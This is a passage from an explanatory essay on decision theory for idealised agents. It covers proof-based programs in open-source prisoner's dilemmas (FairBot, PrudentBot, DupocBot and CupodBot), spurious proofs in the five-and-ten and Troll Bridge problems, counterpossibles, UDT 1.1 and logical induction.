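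However, FairBot follows a fixed rule that its programmer selected, rather than choosing as UDT recommends. It never compares the utilities of cooperating and defecting or supposes that its own output is something else. The result shows that programs can deduce a link between their moves without a reference class, but not that an agent comparing its options would follow FairBot's rule.

### PrudentBot

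FairBot's rule is not optimal even against simple opponents. For example, CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. FairBot proves that CooperateBot will cooperate and cooperates in return, although it would have made an extra $1,000 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues think it is misleading to call CooperateBot an agent, which may make cooperating with it look like decency. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could have mutated and made the person much sicker, with a small chance of causing a wider outbreak, but it hasn't. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus has cooperated. Nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it, since the virus's behavior doesn't depend on predicting what the person will do.

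They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent will defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to recognize a FairBot. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't show this itself, because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates.

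The table gives the move that each program on the left makes against each opponent, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | D | D | C | D | D |
| FairBot | C | D | D | C | C |
| PrudentBot | D | D | D | C | C |

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot needs something like its check on how its opponent treats DefectBot in order to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. They define "modal agents" as programs whose moves depend only on what is provable about how the opponent treats them and certain simpler programs. If a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because once PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that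 FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

Modal agents also respond, in a precise sense, to what a program does instead of how it is written. If PA proves that two opponents behave alike against every program, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy but defects against a rewritten version that always makes the same moves.

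An agent can't always ignore source code, however, because its opponent's move may depend on that code. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with anything that provably cooperates with FairBot. JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot against every opponent, and no modal agent can exploit it. But it can be exploited by a program that cooperates with one particular version of FairBot and defects against everything else. JustBot proves that this program cooperates with FairBot and so cooperates with it, while the program defects because JustBot's code is different. A program can reward or punish any feature of its opponent's code, so no program does best against every opponent.

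Barasz and colleagues didn't claim to have shown that rational agents will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Real players rarely have a reliable copy of each other's source code, and the proof searches could take impractically long.

### Searches that end

FairBot as described may search forever, since there are infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch addressed this in 2019 with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A bounded FairBot searches proofs of at most *k* symbols and defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. Two of these programs cooperate with each other once *k* is large enough. The Löbian argument avoids an infinite regress, in which the first proves that the second proves that the first cooperates, and so on, which would never fit within the limit.

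We don't yet know how large *k* has to be. Levine lists this as an open problem: find an explicit threshold for a specific proof system and way of encoding proofs, which includes showing that the system meets a condition of Critch's theorem. For now, we know that sufficiently powerful programs can find the link between them, but not how much computation they need.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify a proof system in full and check their results with the proof assistant Lean 4. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, they prove only that it depends on that question. They also settle a match between DupocBot and CupodBot that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is another name for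 the bounded FairBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. The axioms treat the two moves symmetrically, so swapping them turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the moves turns one of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it would cooperate. A sound proof system rules this out, so both searches fail. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of *k*.

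The two programs always make opposite moves against each other, although their code is almost the same. The proof establishes this without anyone deciding whether they are similar enough to belong to one class. Someone compiling a list of correlated copies might well put them together and wrongly assume that they make the same move.

Duclaux and colleagues also model programs that can't read each other's exact code. Each program instead receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A modified DupocBot adds up the probabilities of those that provably cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. Unlike the original, it can be exploited by a defector if the distribution gives enough probability to such programs. In the extreme case, each player can always replace its program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent.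 Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only pure equilibrium outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both players defect.

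## Whether deduction from a false supposition gives the right counterfactuals

Drescher gave an early warning about agents that deduce the consequences of their own choices. Suppose an agent has seven possible actions, from A1, worth 1, to A7, worth 7. The agent works out the value of A7 and then considers A6. It knows that it always chooses an action with the highest value and that A7 is worth 7, so it deduces that if it chooses A6, A6 must be worth at least 7.

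The conclusion follows from the supposition, given what the agent knows about itself. But A6 is worth 6, so the agent has derived a contradiction from "I choose A6" and could go on to deduce that choosing A6 would earn it a billion.

### Observing a choice and supposing one

An onlooker who didn't know what A6 was worth, and saw a reliable maximizer choose it over an action worth 7, should make the same inference and conclude that A6 was worth at least 7. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that this holds "if-evidentially" but not "if-counterfactually", and that an agent needs the counterfactual "if" to choose. TDT's surgery provides it by cutting the output off from the calculations that led to it, so A6 is still worth 6 when the agent supposes that it chooses A6.

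An agent that reasons only by deduction has no causal arrows to cut. "If A6 is worth less than A7, I won't choose A6" harmlessly describes how the agent decides. But in standard logic it is equivalent to "if I choose A6, then A6 isn't worth less than A7", the inference that caused the trouble.

One of the two repairs Yudkowsky proposed is to separate physical deduction from logical deduction. The agent would work out what physical objects would do if its output were A6, but it wouldn't revise mathematical facts, such as the value its own formula gives to A6. This blocks Drescher's inference, but it could also block inferences the agent needs. In Nesov's world2(), the agent gets the million only by using a theorem that the predictor's program, agent2(), returns the same output as its own. Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson also depended on inferences of this kind.

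The other repair is to order logical facts as we order causes and effects. The values of the actions would come before the choice and stay fixed, while the output of a predictor's program would come after it and change. Within a single program, it is natural to use the order of calculation, since the agent calculates the 6 and the 7 before it compares them. But two separately written programs have no common order of calculation, and a proof that their outputs are equal doesn't establish which output comes first.

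Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake. He had meant the example to show that anyone who reasons counterfactually must specify what to hold fixed, and that each way of doing so gives the word "if" a different meaning.

### Five dollars or ten

Proof-based agents can make a similar mistake in a much simpler problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Its world program is:

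```
def world():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
```

The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although we would expect it to find none.

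To see why, let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose PA proves *P*. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof that favors the $5, so it takes the $5.
2. The first half of *P* is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a false premise implies anything.
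4. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. PA can establish this by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is a spurious proof. The claim that taking the $10 "leads to" nothing is true only because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved that claim. Every line of the proof is valid, so the agent won't find an error by thinking longer.

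Slepnev's original algorithm avoids this trap because it compares all the proofs it finds and acts on the one with the highest utility. As in Newcomb's problem, it can prove only one utility for each act, so the proof that the $10 bill yields 10 rules out a proof that it yields 0. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, in contrast, needs only one proof in favor of the $5 to take it.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they tilted the example by making $10 the default. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what each bill yields, then takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, since the genuine proof is very short in this world.

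People seem to manage without any of this. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what would be true if she took the $5, such as that she would have to be blind. She still expects that taking the $5 would leave her with less money, so these ideas do no harm. The formal agent's absurd beliefs are about the better option, and they stop the agent from taking it.

### Valid proofs from a bad adviser

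Benja Fallenstein first noticed that spurious proofs threaten UDT. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) illustrates the problem with a program. The agent receives a proof from an adviser and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem its own way. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10.

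The adviser searches for a proof of the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5". If the adviser finds a proof, the agent accepts it, takes action 1 and gets 5. That makes the statement true, since the second half again has a false premise. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so the adviser finds it and the agent settles for 5.

The agent checked the adviser's reasoning and found no errors, because the reasoning was valid. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid arguments, since valid arguments could lead it to choose any action.

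An agent could also mislead itself by accident. Suppose we add a long calculation to the branch of the world program that returns 10. The genuine proof that this branch is better must now include the calculation, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof doesn't depend on the details of the branch, so it stays about as short as before. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs could then find the spurious proof first. If we change the program again so that the long branch returns 0, the spurious proof leads to the right action, and we can't tell from the agent's success whether its reasoning was sound.

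The misleading probability function from the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had a similar fault. The commenter who devised it had once hoped to grade such functions by how much probability they gave to false statements. This function would have passed, because the conditionals it favored were both true. In Slepnev's example, the misleading conditional is provable as well as true.

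### Doubt and experiment

One response is that no real agent can be certain of what it will do, since a program may know its own code perfectly but not the state of the hardware it runs on. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about the case where it does face it.

An agent that gives zero probability to taking the $5 can't calculate what to expect if it does, because the formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. Giving it a tiny probability makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still be useless. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning if it did. If that is its only reason for going left, it has made a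 mistake.

A better idea is for the agent to sometimes take an action at random and record what happens. The agent mustn't be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat these experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. With enough similar problems, the experiments give it realistic expectations about actions it would otherwise never take.

But by experimenting, an agent learns what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a would-be security guard whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not predict a rare, random theft and so hire the agent anyway, but would reject an agent that stole regularly. An agent that learned from its random thefts would conclude that it benefits from stealing.

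Random choices also bring back the question of copies. In Slepnev's original version of Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent once for the prediction and once for the choice. Suppose each call independently has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a coin toss between the two options. If the agent normally takes both boxes, the prediction is "B alone" only 0.5 percent of the time. The agent can then expect $5,000 on the rare occasions when it takes only B, and $6,000 when it takes both. If it normally takes only B, the figures are $995,000 and $996,000, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000 in either case.

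If a single coin toss governed both calls, it would give the answer intended for UDT, $1,000,000 against $1,000. A commenter suggested using randomness in this way, and another participant replied that the copies would have to randomize together, which isn't realistic in a prisoner's dilemma. A shared coin would also require someone to decide which programs share it, and those programs would be a reference class.

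### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's repair was an extra rule that makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) built an agent around this rule. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will finish. The agent uses it to check whether a statement has a proof, since a program that searches for a proof finishes only if there is one. The agent then takes three steps.

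1. If PA proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action.
2. For each action, it finds a utility that PA proves it would get by taking that action. If it can't do this for every action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest utility.

A choice between $5 and $10 shows how this helps. PA can prove from the world program's code alone that taking the $10 yields 10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10 under its first rule, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, there is no spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 0.

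Slepnev's earlier algorithm needed a maximum proof length, which the problem did not determine. The new agent has no such limit and meets a clear standard of success: if PA proves that some action is best, the agent takes it. Slepnev was reluctant to call the agent optimal when some actions have no provable utility, which often happens in games between players with different payoffs. The agent also needs a halting oracle, which no one can build, so the model defines good choice without providing a practical method for it.

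### Searching from the best outcome down

The order in which an agent searches can serve the same purpose as Nesov's rule. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that have an oracle and know their own search order. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that it can prove. It always records either the true utility or the first on the list. If PA proved any false utility for an action, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take that action, and then every utility on the list would be provable, including the first.

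Suppose the agent starts with the value 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent leaves with $5. The argument fails if the agent starts with 10 for both bills, because a proof that it won't take the $10 would lead it to record 10 for that bill and take it.

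Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this kind can guarantee the best result, whatever the world program is, only by beginning with the highest possible utility for every action. This amounts to playing chicken, because an action the agent could prove it won't take would look as good as possible.

He doesn't find the strategy attractive. The agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep this feature if it could rewrite its own code. The strategy is also hard to extend to probabilities. The natural equivalent is to take any action that has zero probability, but in one framework this might raise that probability only to an infinitely small amount.

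The proof-based algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein describe has this order built in. It starts with the best outcome and checks, for each policy, whether PA proves that the policy leads to it. If no policy passes, it moves on to the next-best outcome. Modal UDT, which Fallenstein developed, applies the same method to problems that we can describe entirely in terms of provability, like the modal agents in the previous section.

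Modal UDT takes the best action without a separate chicken rule, provided that its proof system is sound and strong enough to prove what each action yields. Suppose the best action yields *u*. The agent first looks for proofs that an action yields something better than *u*. A sound system contains none, for the same reason that Slepnev's original agent couldn't prove that it would get a billion. The agent then looks for proofs that an action yields *u*, finds the one for the best action, and takes that action.

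The guarantee doesn't cover what the algorithm concludes about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein imagine applying it to a program that always returns Low, in a game that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that returning Med would yield 3, and the algorithm may name Med as the program's best policy. They ask whether it makes sense to say what would happen if such a program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

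The guarantee also doesn't cover problems in which the outcome depends on what is provable about the agent. Suppose action 2 always gives the second-best outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless there is a proof that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. An agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because a sound system can't prove that it won't take action 1. But to establish this in advance, modal UDT would have to prove "if I take action 1, there is no proof that I don't". This is equivalent to "if there is a proof that I don't take action 1, then I don't", and by Löb's theorem PA proves that only if it also proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. PA can't prove this, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking action 1. So modal UDT takes action 2.

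### The troll under the bridge

Demski's Troll Bridge problem is harder to repair, because the agent proves that a safe action would be harmful. The agent must choose whether to cross a bridge. If it crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. If it crosses safely, it gets 10, and if it stays at home, it gets 0. Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so the agent should cross.

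Suppose that the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. PA can then reason as follows.

1. If the agent crosses, it has found a proof that crossing yields 10.
2. PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent crosses when it has one. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses and gets 10.
3. An agent that crosses gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
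4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

So PA proves that if the agent crosses, it loses 10. The agent stays at home. Modal UDT does too.

Searching for the best outcome first doesn't help, because this proof doesn't rely on first showing that the agent won't cross. It treats crossing as evidence that the agent's logic is broken. An onlooker who saw the agent cross might reasonably conclude that, but crossing doesn't make arithmetic inconsistent. The mistake resembles refusing to chew gum because chewing is evidence of a harmful gene, even though chewing doesn't cause the gene.

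Experiments can mislead the agent in the same way. If the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment, every experiment will confirm that crossing is dangerous.

Two proposals use proof length to try to separate good conditionals from bad ones. A commenter on Slepnev's halting-oracle post suggested rejecting a conditional if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise. Someone replied that changing the formal system to make some proofs longer could defeat the test. Scott Garrabrant later conjectured, roughly, that a conclusion really follows from a supposition if its proof is much shorter than the proof of its opposite.

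*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses an agent much like the one at the bridge. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields 10. By the reasoning above, PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. Unless PA proves falsehoods, it doesn't also prove that the agent gets 10. Under the conjecture, the right counterfactual would therefore be that action 1 yields 0, although it seems clear that the agent would have received 10.

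### What philosophers make of impossible suppositions

Philosophers face a related difficulty with counterpossibles, which are conditionals that suppose something impossible. On the usual account, "if X were true, Y would be true" means that Y is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which X is true. If X is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional counts as true whatever Y is.

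Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT often doesn't need impossible suppositions. He prefers CDT, but accepts FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. When an agent supposes that its decision algorithm returns "take both", "my decision algorithm" can refer to the particular function the agent actually uses, and then the supposition may be impossible. It can also refer to whichever function the agent would be using, and then the agent is only imagining that it had a different one. Kocurek thinks the second reading gives FDT's usual advice and suits people better, since few of us know our own algorithm. The two readings coincide for an agent that is certain it would have the same function whatever that function returned. People are rarely certain of this, but software that can read its own code may be.

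Like Schwarz's similar suggestion, this leaves open whether a twin would have been different too.

Kocurek describes several approaches for agents that do need impossible suppositions. We could add impossible worlds and rank them by their similarity to ours, or extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts. He is most interested in treating an impossible supposition as a change in what our words mean. For example, to suppose that agent() returns 2, we would let "agent()" stand for some function that does return 2, and then ask what would be true under that interpretation.

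This also answers an objection from Schwarz, who worried that impossible suppositions would break the rules of probability. If we suppose that a statement and its denial are both true, each seems to get a probability of 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" may have an unusual meaning in the supposition while keeping its ordinary meaning in the rules of probability, in which case the rules still hold.

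None of these approaches specifies what else should change. In world2(), we would have to decide whether to reinterpret "agent2()" along with "agent()", or whether a world where the two programs give different outputs is more like ours than one where both change. A list of copies would settle this. Kocurek accepts that context has to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable. He doubts that one ranking or graph will suit every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones work best.

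### Substituting or deducing

An agent can avoid false suppositions by substituting constants for the calls to its own program. In the five-and-ten problem, it gets 5 from one constant and 10 from the other, without involving Löb's theorem. In the bridge problem, replacing the agent's choice with "cross" doesn't affect whether PA is consistent, so an agent that trusts PA will cross.

| | Substitution at listed call sites | Deduction, starting with the best outcome |
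|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | Takes the $10 | Takes the $10 |
| Newcomb's problem, world2() | Takes both boxes and gets $1,000 | Takes only B and gets $1,000,000 |
| Troll Bridge | Crosses and gets 10 | Stays and gets 0 |

The result for world2() assumes that only the calls to agent() are on the list and that the deducing agent can prove that agent2() agrees with it. Benson-Tilsen notes that substitution would evaluate actions correctly in his own model, but he uses deduction because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves.

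Substitution requires someone to list the places where the agent's algorithm appears. Demski and Garrabrant observe that when we imagine putting different agents into a problem, we have already divided the world into the agent and everything else, "which is most of the work!" Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognize its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is disguised or written in a foreign programming language. Proof-based UDT relies on proofs, rather than a supplied list, to identify where the algorithm appears.

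One possible compromise is to accept only conditionals that the agent can prove without examining its own code. Such a proof would work for any program in the agent's place, so it can't be spurious the way the five-and-ten proof is. But it also can't show that agent2() agrees with agent(), because that depends on agent()'s code.

Another compromise is for the agent to first look for programs that provably return the same output as its own, and then substitute for all of them together. The search doesn't require supposing anything false. In world2(), the agent would find agent2(), replace both programs together and take the million. It would still need something like the chicken rule, because an agent that could prove that it returns 1 could also prove that its output matches that of every program that returns 1, and even the "1" painted on a block of wood.

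This list would leave out CupodBot, which always makes the opposite move to DupocBot. To include such cases, the agent would have to list everything that provably depends on its output in any way. It would then have to prove what each thing does for each possible output, including those it won't return, which again requires deduction from a false supposition. The troll would also be on the list, because PA proves that he destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and leaves it alone if the agent doesn't.

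Newer work assumes the relevant counterfactuals instead of deriving them. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism needs neither a list of copies nor a proof from a false premise, but only because its hypotheses already contain the counterfactuals. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies agents that can modify themselves, and relies on the description of each decision problem to specify that a modification affects only the agent's future.

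The pragmatic version of FDT from July 2026 comes closest to having both virtues. Its agent doesn't start with a list, and it doesn't rely on spurious proofs. It would take the $10, because it would find no useful match and do what CDT recommends. It would also cross the bridge, since crossing doesn't cause PA to be inconsistent. But it has trouble with world2(), because one of its main tests is to feed two processes many inputs and see whether their outputs ever differ, and neither agent() nor agent2() takes any input. Each has a single output, which the block of wood could match just as well. The agent would have to compare how the two programs work, and the proposal leaves that comparison largely to common sense.

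## Agents that are similar but not identical

An agent that can't prove what another program will do may still think they will probably make the same choice. People are nearly always in this position. Whether they should cooperate depends on the payoffs and how likely their choices are to match.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other player's choice matches the agent's, whichever choice the agent makes. Then:

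- cooperating is worth 2*p*
- defecting is worth *p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is 3 − 2*p*

Cooperating is better when *p* is greater than 3/4. An agent that is 70 percent sure of a match should therefore defect, since its expected payoff is 1.6 from defecting and 1.4 from cooperating. With the million-dollar payoffs used earlier, the threshold was only 0.5005.

The agent can't find *p* by counting how often players match. Suppose that 90 percent of players cooperate, each deciding independently. Two of them will make the same choice 82 percent of the time, which is above 3/4. But an agent whose choice has no bearing on the other player's would get 1.8 on average by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting. As with the two machines and their caution levels, the agent needs to know how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if the agent supposes that it will cooperate rather than defect. With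 these payoffs, the difference must be more than 1/2 for cooperation to be the better choice.

Soares suggests dividing such problems into cases, much as pragmatic FDT does. If the other player's reasoning tracks the agent's perfectly with probability *r*, and the two choices are otherwise unconnected, the agent should cooperate when *r* is above 1/2. For example, a predictor who reasons correctly 95 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin is right 97.5 percent of the time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubted that we can always split a predictor's accuracy this way, and Soares agreed that we can't. Either way, the agent needs some way to estimate the probability.

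### Copies that must choose differently

The most obvious source of correlation between agents is a shared program. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) points out that two runs of the program match only if both receive the same description of the problem, without irrelevant details such as the time and place. If two players with the same algorithm both decide to toss a coin, their decisions match even if the coins land differently.

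It is less clear what to expect when the descriptions differ. In February 2010 Dai found that his theory handled such cases badly. In his example, someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. Both care about the total.

In the first version of UDT, each copy considers only its own output on its own input. If copy 1 believes that copy 2 will make the same choice as it does, both options seem to yield nothing. If it believes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both seem to yield $20. In either case copy 1 is indifferent, so it falls back on some fixed rule, such as taking the first option alphabetically. Copy 2 reasons the same way, so both choose A and get nothing.

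Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has each copy put its number aside at first and consider every possible rule for turning numbers into choices.

| Choice if number 1 | Choice if number 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Both copies do this calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same row. Each copy looks at its number only after choosing the row, then takes the action the row lists for that number.

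McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the change formally. The mathematical intuition module no longer estimates what would happen if the agent gave one output on one input. It takes a whole input-output map *f* instead, and the agent finds the map that maximizes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

where M(*f*, E) is the module's probability that the world programs will have the history E if the agent follows *f*, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent can do all of this before it receives any input.

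Someone objected that the first version could succeed too, with the right module. If copy 1 believes that A yields $20 and B yields nothing, and copy 2 believes the reverse, they choose differently and collect the money. Another participant called this cheating, because whoever wrote the module had already picked the plan. The reply was that nobody had explained where the module's beliefs come from in either version.

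An irrelevant difference in input can lead an agent to a worse choice. Demski describes an agent that must press a red or a green button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second try, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. Suppose it thinks that its other try will be green with probability *q*, whatever it does now. Pressing green is worth 10*q* and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so it presses red if *q* is below 1/3, and may end up with $5. If the experimenter doesn't reveal which try it is, the two inputs are identical, and the first version of UDT presses green both times. UDT 1.1 presses green both times whether or not the experimenter reveals which try it is.

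Choosing a whole map also helps identify what should match between agents. Suppose Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. An experimenter tells Alice to press 1 and Bob to press 2. If both obey, each gets $500; if only one obeys, each gets $100; if neither does, they get nothing. If Alice assumes that Bob will press the same number as she does, exactly one of them will obey no matter which button she presses, so she expects $100 either way. Yet obeying is better for her whatever Bob does. If she instead assumes that they both follow the same rule, "obey" yields $500 each and "disobey" yields nothing.

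The agent may also wonder how far its link extends to versions of itself that have seen different evidence. Demski varies the coin game by using a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The predictor shows the agent some practice tosses, then tosses once more. On heads she asks for $10, and on tails she pays $100 if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In one version, she considers what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. The agent should then pay unless it thinks the chance of heads is above 10/11. After nine heads in nine practice tosses, its estimate is exactly 10/11, so it should refuse if a tenth practice toss also lands heads.

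In the other version, the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen in the practice tosses. The agent should then pay even after ten heads, because a rule of paying in that situation also increases its reward in histories where those tosses went differently. The agent has the same program and evidence in both versions, but it chooses differently because it knows how the predictor works in each. It doesn't have to decide which of its possible selves count as the same agent.

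UDT 1.1 has two limits, however. First, the number of maps grows so quickly that two options and 30 possible inputs give more than a billion. Demski doubts that anyone could build a powerful agent that settles all its choices in one calculation, since real agents have to do some new thinking when a situation arises. Second, the theory links only an agent's own outputs on different inputs. If the other player runs a different program that behaves similarly, the module still has to estimate how the agent's map bears on that program's choice.

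### Probabilities for unproved claims

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for making such estimates. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs will do, and improves them as it runs longer.

The method works like a market. Each sentence has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the ticket's price is the sentence's probability. The traders are all the betting strategies a computer can carry out efficiently. The method sets prices so that no trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

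This is a weaker standard than the usual one. Philosophers often defend the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker could sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets guaranteed to lose money. Demski points out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the customer. In mathematics, someone who has done more calculation can always find such bets, so Garrabrant and his colleagues require only that the bets be hard to find.

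A logical inductor can learn regularities long before it can prove them. If it can't yet calculate a distant digit of π, and there is no efficient way to predict such digits, it will eventually assign each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10 percent. Likewise, if two programs have agreed in every case it has checked, it can assign a high probability to their agreeing in the next one.

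This could help the agent whose twin runs a million lines of translated code. Suppose the market gives a probability of 0.5 to "I cooperate", 0.45 to "we both cooperate", and 0.05 to "I defect and the twin cooperates". Dividing each of the last two by the probability of the agent's own act gives a 90 percent chance that the twin cooperates if the agent cooperates, and a 10 percent chance if the agent defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent can then calculate an expected payoff of 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, without a list of copies or a proof that the programs match.

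The division is unreliable when the agent almost never performs one of the acts. If the probability of "I cooperate" is one in a million, a change of half a millionth in the price of "we both cooperate" moves the estimated chance of a match by 50 percentage points. Traders have little reason to correct the error, because both tickets become worthless when the agent defects. An agent could therefore keep defecting because of a false belief about its twin and never get the evidence that would correct it. Random experiments would help only if the twin experimented at the same moments.

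A logical inductor learns from past cases without being told which ones count. One trader can bet on the record of all past games, another only on games against programs in the same language, and a third only on games between machines with similar settings. The inductor has to set prices that none of them can exploit. In effect, it tries out all the reference classes it can describe efficiently. These are classes in the statistician's sense, and the inductor doesn't assume that their members give the same output. For example, it can learn that DupocBot and CupodBot always make opposite moves, even though the two programs are similar.

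That answer is much better for an agent with a long history than for one facing a single game, because the guarantees concern the long run. Early on, the prices depend on which traders the designer gave the most money, and Demski warns that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". The designer also decides which problems the agent meets and in what order.

### Evidence about similar people

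EDT does not need a special module to connect one agent's choice with another's, because it treats the agent's own act as evidence about other agents' acts, however the connection arose.

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld applied this idea to agents who can never meet. If the universe is large enough, or is one of many, there are probably many agents who think about decisions much as we do but have different goals. When one of them decides to help the others with their goals, it gains evidence that others are deciding to help with its own. Oesterheld argued that such agents should therefore pursue a compromise among their values. They don't need to be copies, as long as they make decisions in similar ways.

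How similar the agents must be depends on the gains from helping. Suppose each agent can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what another, randomly chosen member of a large group values. An agent that helps gives up 1 unit. If its decision to help raises the probability that it receives help by *d*, it gains 3*d* in expectation, so helping is worthwhile when *d* is above 1/3.

Suppose that a fifth of the group think so much like the agent that they always decide as it does, while the others' choices are unrelated to its own. On average *d* is 0.2, so the agent gains 0.6 and loses 1. But if the members of that fifth can recognize each other and help only each other, *d* is 1, and each gains 3 and loses 1. In principle an evidential agent could estimate *d* separately for every other agent, without a reference class, but it can't examine agents in distant parts of the universe.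 It has to reason about kinds of agent, and its decision depends on how it sorts them.

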